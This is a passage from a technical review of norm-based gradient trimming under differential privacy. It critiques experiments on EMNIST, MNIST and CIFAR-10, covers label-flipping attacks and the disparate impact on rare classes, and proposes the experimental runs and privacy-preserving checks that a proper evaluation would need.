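| Inputs, 10% | 74.58 | 69.60 | 74.01 | 80.95 | 77.80 | 81.04 |
| Inputs, 20% | 73.79 | 70.04 | 74.76 | 79.43 | 78.99 | 80.74 |
| Gradients, 10% | 72.97 | 71.75 | 76.19 | 76.59 | 77.32 | 77.73 |
| Gradients, 20% | 71.22 | 70.76 | 74.65 | 75.69 | 76.68 | 77.17 |

At ε = 2, DP-SGD was more accurate than the worst-case version in all seven rows, by 0.5 to 5 points. At ε = 2.5, the worst-case version was more accurate in four of the seven rows, but by less than one point each time. So trimming with worst-case noise was at best slightly more accurate than not trimming, even when a fifth of the data was corrupt.

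The worst-case version lost less accuracy than DP-SGD when the data was corrupted. With 20% of labels wrong at ε = 2, its accuracy fell 2.9 points from its clean result, while DP-SGD's fell 5.9 points. Reporting only these drops would make the worst-case version look better, even though its model was still less accurate than DP-SGD's.

The accuracy lost to trimming on clean data can also be expressed as a loss of privacy. The worst-case version reached 79.15% accuracy at ε = 2.5. Linear interpolation between DP-SGD's two clean results estimates that it would reach the same accuracy at an ε of about 2.16.

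The tested version beat DP-SGD in 11 of the 12 corrupted settings, mostly by one to three points and by 1.35 on average. The exception was 10% damaged inputs at ε = 2, where it was 0.6 points behind. On clean data it lost 0.9 points at ε = 2 and 2.0 at ε = 2.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to dropping examples that the model still gets wrong.

### Whether a gain of one to three points is real

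Wang and colleagues state in the conference version's checklist that the appendix gives error bars, but the accuracy tables there contain only averages. If each method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of s·√(2/5), or about 0.63s. The average gain of 1.35 points is then at least twice its standard error only if s is at most about 1.1.

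Accuracy can vary widely between runs. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports a test with 20% flipped labels and five seeds. Accuracy averaged 72.8% for plain averaging and 77.5% for a trimmed mean, with standard deviations of 33 and 28 points. If the runs were independent, the difference of nearly five points has a standard error of about 19, so it is no evidence that trimming helped. Accuracy probably varies much less when training on a single server, but nobody can tell how much less unless the spread is reported.

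Winning 11 of 12 settings is also less convincing than it looks, because the settings share a dataset, a network and training parameters, and the two values of ε are two points in the same kind of training run. A method that trained faster would therefore score higher in nearly every row. Speed matters a lot here, since DP-SGD gained 5.8 points on clean data between ε = 2 and ε = 2.5.

The tested version's largest gains over DP-SGD, 3.2 and 3.4 points, came with corrupted gradients at ε = 2, but removing those gradients can hardly explain the gains. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the corrupting noise gives a gradient a length of about 1,000, and clipping then shrinks it to a vector of length 1 in an essentially random direction. Fifty-one such vectors, or 20% of a batch, mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 7, compared with about 70 for privacy noise with a multiplier of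 0.7. The corrupted gradients therefore do nearly all their damage by replacing 51 uncorrupted ones, which no filter can restore. Most of the gain probably comes from something else, such as the amount of privacy noise, the number of training steps or chance.

The number of training steps is a possible explanation, because it depends on how the privacy accountant treats the test. Wang and colleagues' theorem for random batches requires more noise than these runs used. If the privacy accounting relied on it anyway, the tested version may have trained for more steps than a true ε of 2 allows.

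### CIFAR-10 and pretrained networks

The other experiments compare only the two trimmed versions with each other. The tested version was more accurate in all 64 comparisons, including those on MNIST, but because these experiments left out DP-SGD, they don't show whether trimming helped.

On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, the test improved the small network's accuracy only slightly. At ε = 7, accuracy on clean data was 57.9% with worst-case noise and 58.9% with tested noise. With 20% of labels wrong, it was 49.7% and 50.9% respectively. Across all settings at ε = 7 and ε = 10, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points.

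The differences were much larger for ResNet18 and VGG11, two bigger image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each on CIFAR-10, with batches of 2,048. Each cell below gives the accuracy with worst-case noise, then with tested noise.

| Corruption | ResNet18, ε = 3 | ResNet18, ε = 5 | VGG11, ε = 3 | VGG11, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.97 / 43.15 | 46.27 / 47.15 | 50.05 / 52.09 | 51.75 / 52.85 |
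| Labels, 10% | 35.84 / 42.55 | 42.05 / 44.77 | 44.03 / 48.73 | 48.78 / 50.24 |
| Labels, 20% | 26.15 / 36.48 | 33.97 / 39.71 | 35.04 / 43.63 | 43.17 / 46.35 |
| Inputs, 10% | 37.91 / 43.15 | 42.54 / 44.93 | 45.59 / 49.57 | 49.60 / 50.74 |
| Inputs, 20% | 36.30 / 41.85 | 41.21 / 43.84 | 43.82 / 47.95 | 48.08 / 48.88 |
| Gradients, 10% | 38.42 / 44.27 | 43.83 / 46.40 | 45.61 / 50.15 | 50.10 / 51.15 |
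| Gradients, 20% | 37.79 / 44.34 | 43.22 / 46.14 | 45.40 / 50.15 | 50.46 / 50.82 |

(For ResNet18 on clean data at ε = 3, the paper prints a gain of 3.18 points, but the two accuracies differ by 4.18. Either the gain or one of the accuracies has a wrong digit.)

With 20% wrong labels at ε = 3, the tested version was more accurate than the worst-case version by 10.3 points on ResNet18 and 8.6 on VGG11. By ε = 5, these leads had shrunk to 5.7 and 3.2 points. The narrowing gap as training continued suggests that the worst-case version was slower to learn rather than permanently worse.

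The step size may be the reason. In the pseudocode, the server multiplies the sum of the gradients by the learning rate without dividing by the number of gradients left after trimming. Both versions used a learning rate of 0.01, but the worst-case version always drops the 512 longest gradients, while the tested version uses all 2,048 whenever its test fails. The worst-case version therefore took shorter steps. Lower noise is a less likely explanation, since with these settings the two versions add about the same amount on average if half the tests fail.

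DP-SGD uses the full batch at every step, so it might have beaten both versions on these networks. The experiment leaves that open.

### Reversed gradients and systematic label errors

Wang and colleagues also tried two more severe faults on EMNIST, again without DP-SGD. In one, they reversed the sign of a gradient. In the other, they numbered the letters from 0 to 25 and replaced label k with 25 − k, so every mislabelled A became a Z.

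| Fault | Worst-case noise, ε = 2 | Tested noise, ε = 2 | Worst-case noise, ε = 2.5 | Tested noise, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic labels, 10% | 72.06 | 75.11 | 76.25 | 78.97 |
| Systematic labels, 20% | 70.72 | 73.85 | 73.69 | 76.67 |
| Reversed gradients, 10% | 69.58 | 75.67 | 75.39 | 78.82 |
| Reversed gradients, 20% | 65.13 | 75.67 | 71.85 | 78.85 |

At ε = 2, the systematic errors did no more harm than random ones. At ε = 2.5 and a ratio of 20%, they lowered the accuracy of both versions by between 2.5 and 4 points more than random errors did. This may be because a model can learn a consistent mistake, and longer training gives it more time to do so.

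The largest gain on EMNIST, 10.5 points, came with reversed gradients and is difficult to explain. Sorting by length cannot pick out reversed gradients, and each one roughly cancels an honest one. The sum is therefore about 80% of what it would be with only honest gradients when the corruption ratio is 10%, and about 60% when it is 20%. The worst-case version became less accurate at the higher ratio, as expected, but the tested version scored 75.67% at both. Neither its trimming rule nor its noise obviously explains this. A DP-SGD run would have shown whether training without trimming was just as stable.

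### Corruption chosen to do harm

All these faults were either random or fixed in advance. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who sees the model at every step and can choose which labels to change each time, but cannot alter the images or the gradients.

For a linear classifier, the best choice has a simple formula. Let Δ_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. Changing the label of an example x from y to c reduces the dot product between the batch's gradient and the honest gradient by

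(Δ_c − Δ_y) · x / N

where N is the batch size. The attacker computes this for every example under its control and every wrong label, then makes the most damaging changes that its budget allows.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, label flips chosen by an attacker did more damage than the same number of random flips. They also worked against a trimmed mean that dropped 10% of the values at each end, where they did nearly as much damage as an attacker who controls whole gradients. For a given number of flips, an attacker who could choose from a larger pool of examples generally did more damage. The experiments used no privacy noise and assumed an attacker who can watch every training step, which few real attackers can do. Still, the results show that a method's accuracy under random label flips can greatly overstate its accuracy under attack.

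The tested version has another weakness that random corruption barely exposes. When too many long gradients make its test fail, the server sums the whole batch. In the EMNIST example, 51 corrupted gradients in random directions contributed a length of about 7 to the sum. If an attacker pointed them all in the same direction, they would contribute 51. Nobody has published an evaluation of the method against this attack.

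### The runs a proper test needs

An experiment needs four methods to separate the effects of trimming and noise: plain SGD, trimming only, noise only, and both together. Each method has to run on clean and corrupted data, which makes eight runs for every kind and ratio of corruption. The table shows which of these runs three studies included.

| Method | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
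| Plain SGD | Guerraoui and colleagues; Nayak | Nayak |
| Trimming or another robust rule only | Nayak | Guerraoui and colleagues; Nayak |
| Noise only | Guerraoui and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Nayak; Wang and colleagues |
| Both | Wang and colleagues | All three |

None of the three studies has all eight. Wang and colleagues have no runs without noise, so their results cannot show how much of trimming's benefit the noise removes. Guerraoui and colleagues reported the spread over five seeds, but used plain averaging only without an attack and the robust rule only under attack. Any difference between those runs therefore mixes the effect of the attack with that of the rule.

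Nayak's small test shows why the missing runs are needed. On corrupted data, trimming raised accuracy by 9.0 points without noise but lowered it by 1.2 points with noise. The noise therefore reduced the benefit of trimming by 10.2 points. Calculating this figure requires runs on corrupted data with and without trimming, each with and without noise.

The clean runs are just as necessary, because without them a model that was already inaccurate can look robust to attack. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), attacks could do little damage when clients added noise and the server used a trimmed mean, partly because accuracy was below 55% before any attack.

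The share of corrupted clients also has to be high enough to show any benefit from trimming. When Nayak varied it from 0% to 35%, plain averaging and trimming both stayed close to their clean accuracy up to about 20%, so an experiment that stopped at 10% would have shown no benefit.

Each method also needs its own tuning. In their MNIST experiments, Islamov and colleagues tried five learning rates and six clipping bounds for every method, and plotted the standard deviation over three seeds. Trying the same settings for each method also kept the privacy loss from tuning equal. They tested flipped labels and an attack in which corrupted clients sent the average of the honest updates multiplied by −10. They did not include DP-SGD with plain averaging, so readers can use the results to compare the robust methods but not to judge whether any of them was needed.

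For the tested version, the most informative extra run would be DP-SGD with its clipping bound lowered from R to τ. This requires changing one setting and would show whether the test achieves anything that stricter clipping does not.

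## Finding out whether trimming removes useful examples

On clean data, every gradient that trimming drops comes from a good example. Averaging fewer gradients leaves more noise in the average, and norm-based trimming also specifically drops the longest ones. A long gradient may come from a bad example, or from a good one that the model still gets wrong and that is most useful for training.

### How trimming weakens the signal

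Suppose we look at the gradients for one parameter in a clean batch of 100 examples. The model has learned 80 of the examples, which have gradients of 0.05, and misclassifies the other 20, which have gradients of 1.0. The average is (80 × 0.05 + 20 × 1.0)/100 = 0.24. Dropping the 25 largest gradients removes all 20 misclassified examples and five learned ones, and the remaining 75 average 0.05. The sum of the gradients falls from 24 to 3.75, while the noise stays the same.

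The amount of signal lost depends on how many examples the model still gets wrong. The table again uses F = 25 and the same two gradient sizes.

| Misclassified, out of 100 | Plain sum | Trimmed sum | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 56 | 69% |
| 50 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 52% |
| 25 | 28.75 | 3.75 | 13% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.75 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.75 | 3.75 | 38% |

Trimming does the least harm early in training, when the model gets most examples wrong. The harm peaks when the number of misclassified examples has fallen to F. From then on, trimming removes all of them from the update, and the model can improve on them only by learning from easier examples that resemble them.

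Trimming also makes mistakes harder to undo. Suppose noise causes the model to get wrong an example it had already learned, and the length of that example's gradient grows from 0.05 to 1.0. In DP-SGD, the longer gradient helps correct the mistake, but trimming drops it until the batch contains more than 25 mistakes.

Gradient length cannot separate good examples from bad ones here. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is proportional to its error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest). Suppose a model has to tell 1s from 7s. If it gives a 7 the correct label with probability 0.97, the error vector is (0.03, −0.03), with a length of 0.04. If it mistakes an oddly written 7 for a 1 with probability 0.97, the error vector is (0.97, −0.97), with a length of 1.37. An ordinary 1 mislabelled as "7" has the same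 error vector if the model also gives 1 a probability of 0.97.

### More accurate with wrong labels than without

Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem on MNIST. As on EMNIST, the worst-case version dropped the 64 longest gradients from each batch of 256. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Corruption | Worst-case noise, ε = 3 | Tested noise, ε = 3 | Worst-case noise, ε = 5 | Tested noise, ε = 5 |
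|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53 | 91.43 | 81.31 | 92.80 |
| Labels, 10% | 90.15 | 93.29 | 89.15 | 94.61 |
| Labels, 20% | 91.33 | 92.70 | 92.47 | 94.08 |
| Inputs, 10% | 89.47 | 92.28 | 86.53 | 93.39 |
| Inputs, 20% | 91.71 | 92.29 | 86.99 | 92.86 |
| Gradients, 10% | 90.27 | 91.70 | 88.41 | 91.68 |
| Gradients, 20% | 91.13 | 91.45 | 88.70 | 90.31 |

With worst-case noise at ε = 3, accuracy rose from 87.53% with no wrong labels to 90.15% with 10% wrong labels and 91.33% with 20%. In both worst-case columns, accuracy was lowest on clean data.

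Wang and colleagues' explanation is that trimming removes more good gradients when fewer are corrupt. A clean batch loses 64 good gradients. At 20% corruption, about 51 gradients in a batch are corrupted, and if they are all among the longest, trimming drops perhaps 13 good ones. Both batches keep 192 good gradients, but these are the shortest 75% of the good gradients in the clean batch and the shortest 94% in the corrupted one, which include most of the hard examples.

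The figure of 13 is a best case. Early in training the model gets nearly everything wrong, so a mislabelled image may not have a longer gradient than the others. Clipping can also create ties that cause trimming to keep corrupted gradients and remove good ones.

The advantage of the tested version fits the same explanation. At ε = 3 it was 3.9 points ahead of the worst-case version on clean data, 1.4 to 3.1 points ahead at 10% corruption and 0.3 to 1.4 points ahead at 20%. The advantage should shrink like this if the tested version helps mainly by returning long, good gradients to the sum. But the noise saving may also shrink as corruption rises, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

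On CIFAR-10, wrong labels steadily lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The number of misclassified examples in each batch may explain the difference. At 88% accuracy on MNIST, a batch of 256 contains about 32 misclassified examples, so F = 64 is enough to remove them all. At 58% on CIFAR-10, a batch of 1,024 contains about 430, and F = 256 leaves at least 174 of them.

Wang and colleagues did not run DP-SGD on MNIST. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reported a run with the same batch size and clipping bound, and a noise multiplier of 0.8. It reached 97.5% accuracy after 60 passes over the data, at an ε of about 6. The network and learning rate were different, so trimming may not account for the whole gap of 10 to 16 points.

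### Less accurate after longer training

On clean MNIST data, the worst-case version's accuracy fell from 87.53% to 81.31% when ε rose from 3 to 5, even though the higher ε allows more training steps with the same noise.

Wang and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on other data. They argue that once training accuracy has peaked, many of the trimmed gradients come from examples the model already classifies correctly. If training continues without those examples under heavy noise, the model may forget them.

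They did not test this explanation. They report neither the accuracy on dropped examples nor a longer MNIST run without trimming, and their other results only partly support forgetting. Accuracy also fell between ε = 3 and ε = 5 in five of the six corrupted settings. But with damaged inputs, it fell by 2.9 points at a ratio of 10% and by 4.7 points at 20%, although trimming should remove fewer good examples at the higher ratio.

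Noise alone can also make longer training harmful. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used DP-SGD without trimming to train a large classifier on photographs of plants and animals. Its accuracy levelled off, then fell with further training.

Another possibility is that mistakes accumulate because trimming keeps removing the gradients that would correct them. With F at a quarter of the batch, this could continue until the model misclassifies about a quarter of the examples, when trimming would no longer remove all of their gradients. The MNIST model's 19% error rate at ε = 5 is consistent with this idea but does not confirm it.

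Three further training runs from the same ε = 3 model would help separate these causes: one with trimming and noise, one with noise only, and one with trimming only. The results of each run should include the number of training examples that go from right to wrong, counted separately for those that trimming often drops and for the rest.

### Long gradients as a sign of useful examples

Research on choosing training data provides independent evidence. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each example by the expected length of its gradient early in training. Using a continuous-time approximation of SGD, they show that when an example is removed from a batch, the rate at which the loss falls on any other example changes by at most a constant times the length of the removed gradient. An engineer can therefore drop an example with a short gradient without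 slowing learning much. Dropping one with a long gradient may slow learning more, but not always, because long gradients sometimes cancel.

In their experiments, the length of the error vector worked even better as a score. With scores averaged over ten training runs, they could discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, or the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, without losing accuracy. Norm-based trimming instead drops the high-scoring examples and keeps the low-scoring ones.

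Leaving out the very highest scorers, however, improved accuracy. Paul and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by score, with harder images scoring higher, and trained on a sliding window that always held 40% of them. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder images, until it included the hardest. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the 50,000. When the researchers replaced 10% of the labels at random, the best window left out more of the highest scorers. These included mislabelled images, but also correctly labelled ones with odd angles or backgrounds.

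So a small amount of trimming can help even on nominally clean data, but an F of 25% reaches far into the useful examples. The comparison is inexact, because Paul and colleagues removed examples permanently and used scores averaged over many runs. Gradient lengths from a single run early in training did not identify the useful examples. Trimming relies on a single model at a single step, so it probably drops a more varied set of examples and is also less reliable at finding the bad ones. (The published paper also reported success with scores computed before any training. A software bug had caused that result, and the corrected version withdraws it.)

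Paul and colleagues advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set. They cite Feldman's theoretical work on examples that are the only representatives of a small group. A model may have to memorize such an example to classify similar cases correctly later.

Later researchers have kept using these scores. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) adapts the gradient score to pretrained language models by computing it only for the newly added classification layer. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes both scores among methods for selecting data.

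### Rare classes and unequal losses

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training data from 5,851 to 500 and compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which remained common.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the damage came from the combination. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient of the 8s started with a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common classes. Clipping therefore shortened the rare class's gradients most, and the noise then hid much of what was left. About a tenth of the test images are 8s, so a loss of 20 points on them lowers overall accuracy by only about two points.

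Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not use trimming, but it would probably make this worse. A batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s, and with F = 64 their long gradients would be among the first removed. Sorting after clipping protects them somewhat, because if 128 gradients are tied at length R and the rule breaks ties at random, each has an even chance of being kept. Sorting by original length removes this protection and could exclude the rare class at almost every step.

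A group's size alone does not determine how much accuracy it loses. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on a rare one. But on Adult and Dutch, two datasets of personal records, the minority group did not always lose more. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) reports earlier research linking the unequal losses to groups with longer gradients, and norm-based trimming acts on gradient length.

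*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. With settings tuned for non-private training, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Tuning the settings for private training instead closed the extra gap on one of the four, narrowed it on another and did not significantly reduce it on the other two. The effect also depended on the measure used. On Adult, DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones.

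### When the plain mean beats the trimmed mean

Trimming can also discard useful information from whole workers. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues analysed this for the case where some workers have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol.

Suppose ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit, and one pixel is lit only in 4s. Before training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the weight that connects this pixel to the answer "4", the worker with the 4s sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine send 0. The plain mean is −0.09, so the model starts to learn the connection. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end discards the −0.9 as an outlier, even though it comes from the only worker with any 4s, and returns 0.

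The theory compares two distances. Let ξ be the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean, and A the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that mean. If f of n workers are poisoned, the bounds on the squared gradient after long training are, apart from constants,

plain mean: (f/n)² · A²

trimmed mean: (f/(n − 2f))² · ξ²

For one poisoned worker in ten, the bounds are 0.010·A² for the plain mean and 0.016·ξ² for the trimmed mean, so the plain mean has the smaller bound if A is less than 1.25 times ξ. For four in ten, they are 0.16·A² and 4·ξ². The simplified formula also understates the trimmed mean's bound, which the detailed proof multiplies by as much as 9(n − f), or 81 for one poisoned worker in ten.

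The paper also proves that no algorithm that ignores the workers' identities can guarantee an error much below (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When workers' data differ enough, A is at most about as large as ξ, and the plain mean has the best possible error up to a constant. For example, if each honest worker holds a single class, a worker with wrong labels stands out no more than an honest worker with a different class.

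In the experiments, one of ten workers replaced digit b with 9 − b, with a probability that varied from 0 to 100%. The table gives the accuracy of a small network on MNIST.

| Workers' data | Labels flipped at one worker | Plain mean | Coordinate-wise trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Different | None | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Different | All | 83.3% | 80.5% |
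| Very different | None | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Very different | All | 85.1% | 72.6% |

The plain mean was more accurate than the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations of data and flipping probability. With very different data and no wrong labels, trimming lowered accuracy by 14.5 points.

Some defences were still worth using. In the row with different data and all labels flipped, the LFighter rule, which clusters the gradients and discards a suspicious cluster, reached 94.5%, 11 points above the plain mean. In a separate test with a linear classifier and data divided evenly at random, the robust rules also did clearly better than the plain mean.

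*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks without a server, in which participants combine their models with their neighbours'. Suppose one participant in ten is poisoned. A participant with three neighbours, one of them poisoned, combines four models, so a quarter of its inputs are poisoned. A robust rule has to tolerate that local share, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on the share in the whole network.

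The usual objection to these results is that they fail when corruption is unbounded. If a worker can send anything, A and the error of the plain mean are both unbounded. *Mean Aggregator* acknowledges this and cites a 2024 paper in which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that certain robust rules are optimal when poisoned data can cause unbounded disturbances.

The reply is weaker when a trusted server clips every gradient, because A then cannot exceed 2R. But A can still be many times ξ if honest gradients are short and similar while corrupted ones have length R, and trimming can then help more. The theorem does not cover clipping, and the experiments trimmed workers' gradients coordinate by coordinate, without privacy noise. The experiments therefore support the argument about per-example trimming only by analogy, but the analogy is close because each example belongs to a single class.

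### Checks on a particular dataset

The most direct check is to lower F, for instance through 64, 32, 16, 8 and 0, while keeping the noise multiplier, the number of training steps and the average step size fixed. At F = 0, norm-based trimming becomes DP-SGD. If accuracy on clean data keeps rising as F falls, trimming hurts accuracy more than it helps. Repeating the runs with planted wrong labels shows whether some F above 0 then gives higher accuracy.

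A further run should drop F gradients at random instead of the F longest. In the batch of 100 at the start of this section, dropping at random leaves an average sum of 18, compared with 3.75 for dropping the longest. Both runs keep the same number of gradients and add the same noise, so any difference in accuracy comes from which gradients they drop. Dropping at random also keeps the global sensitivity at R, provided each record's random number is independent of the others.

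The engineer should also find out which examples trimming drops repeatedly. If F is a quarter of the batch and dropping were random, an example that entered 100 batches would be dropped about 25 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. Chance doesn't explain 90 drops, so someone has to look at such an example to learn whether its label is wrong or it is merely hard. Comparing 200 of the most often dropped examples with 200 random ones shows whether wrong labels are more common among the often-dropped examples.

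Such records need long runs because, with 60,000 examples and batches of 256, an example enters a batch only about once in 234 steps. It is quicker to rank the whole dataset by gradient length at a few points in training, preferably over several runs. *Coresets from Trajectories* counts the sweep for gradient lengths as extra computation, but DP-SGD already computes the length of every gradient in its batches.

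Planting label errors in the training data lets researchers measure how selective trimming is. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 256 contains about 13 mislabelled examples. Trimming with F = 64 would then remove about 51 correctly labelled examples, even if the ranking put every mislabelled one first.

Researchers should compare accuracy by class with that of DP-SGD at the same ε, since DP-SGD also reduces accuracy more for some classes than others. Results for small classes need careful interpretation because, at 90% accuracy, the standard error is about four percentage points for a class with 50 test images, compared with about one for a class with 1,000. If the data describe people, the comparison should also cover groups defined by attributes such as age or sex, using more than one measure of performance.

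### The privacy cost of looking

Engineers can run all these checks on similar public data without any loss of privacy, although that data may lack the rare cases that matter most. If an authorized engineer inspects raw logs from private data, the published model keeps its privacy guarantee only if nothing in the logs influences what gets published. But engineers usually inspect the logs in order to change F, which makes the final model depend on the private data in a way that the privacy accounting doesn't include.

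A list of frequently dropped records identifies individuals, so it should stay inside the organization. Noisy totals are safer to use. To measure accuracy by class, the engineer can count right and wrong answers for each class in a held-out private dataset. Adding or removing one record changes a single count by 1, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε to each count protects the whole set. The check is least informative for rare classes, which trimming is most likely to harm. With ε = 0.1 and 90% accuracy, the noise adds an error of about 1.3 percentage points for a class of 1,000 images, but about 26 points for a class of 50.

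Counting long gradients works better for a class of moderate size. The engineer could use an already private model to rank all 60,000 training examples by gradient length, then count how many of the top 15,000 belong to each class. One extra record can add 1 to one class's count and take 1 from another's, so the noise must have a scale of 2/ε. At ε = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 28. If class sizes are public, that is under 6 percentage points for a class of 500, so the engineer could still tell if trimming would remove 90% of the class instead of the expected 25%.

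Repeated training uses more of the privacy budget than any other check. Five runs with different values of F, each at ε = 2, add up to ε = 10 under simple composition if the engineer sees all the results. Private selection can reduce this total. Demelius and colleagues point out that settings copied from non-private training can also leak information, and that the privacy accounting omits this leakage. They also cite measurements in which tuning leaked far less than the theoretical bounds allow, and hardly anything when the attacker had no control over steps such as validation.
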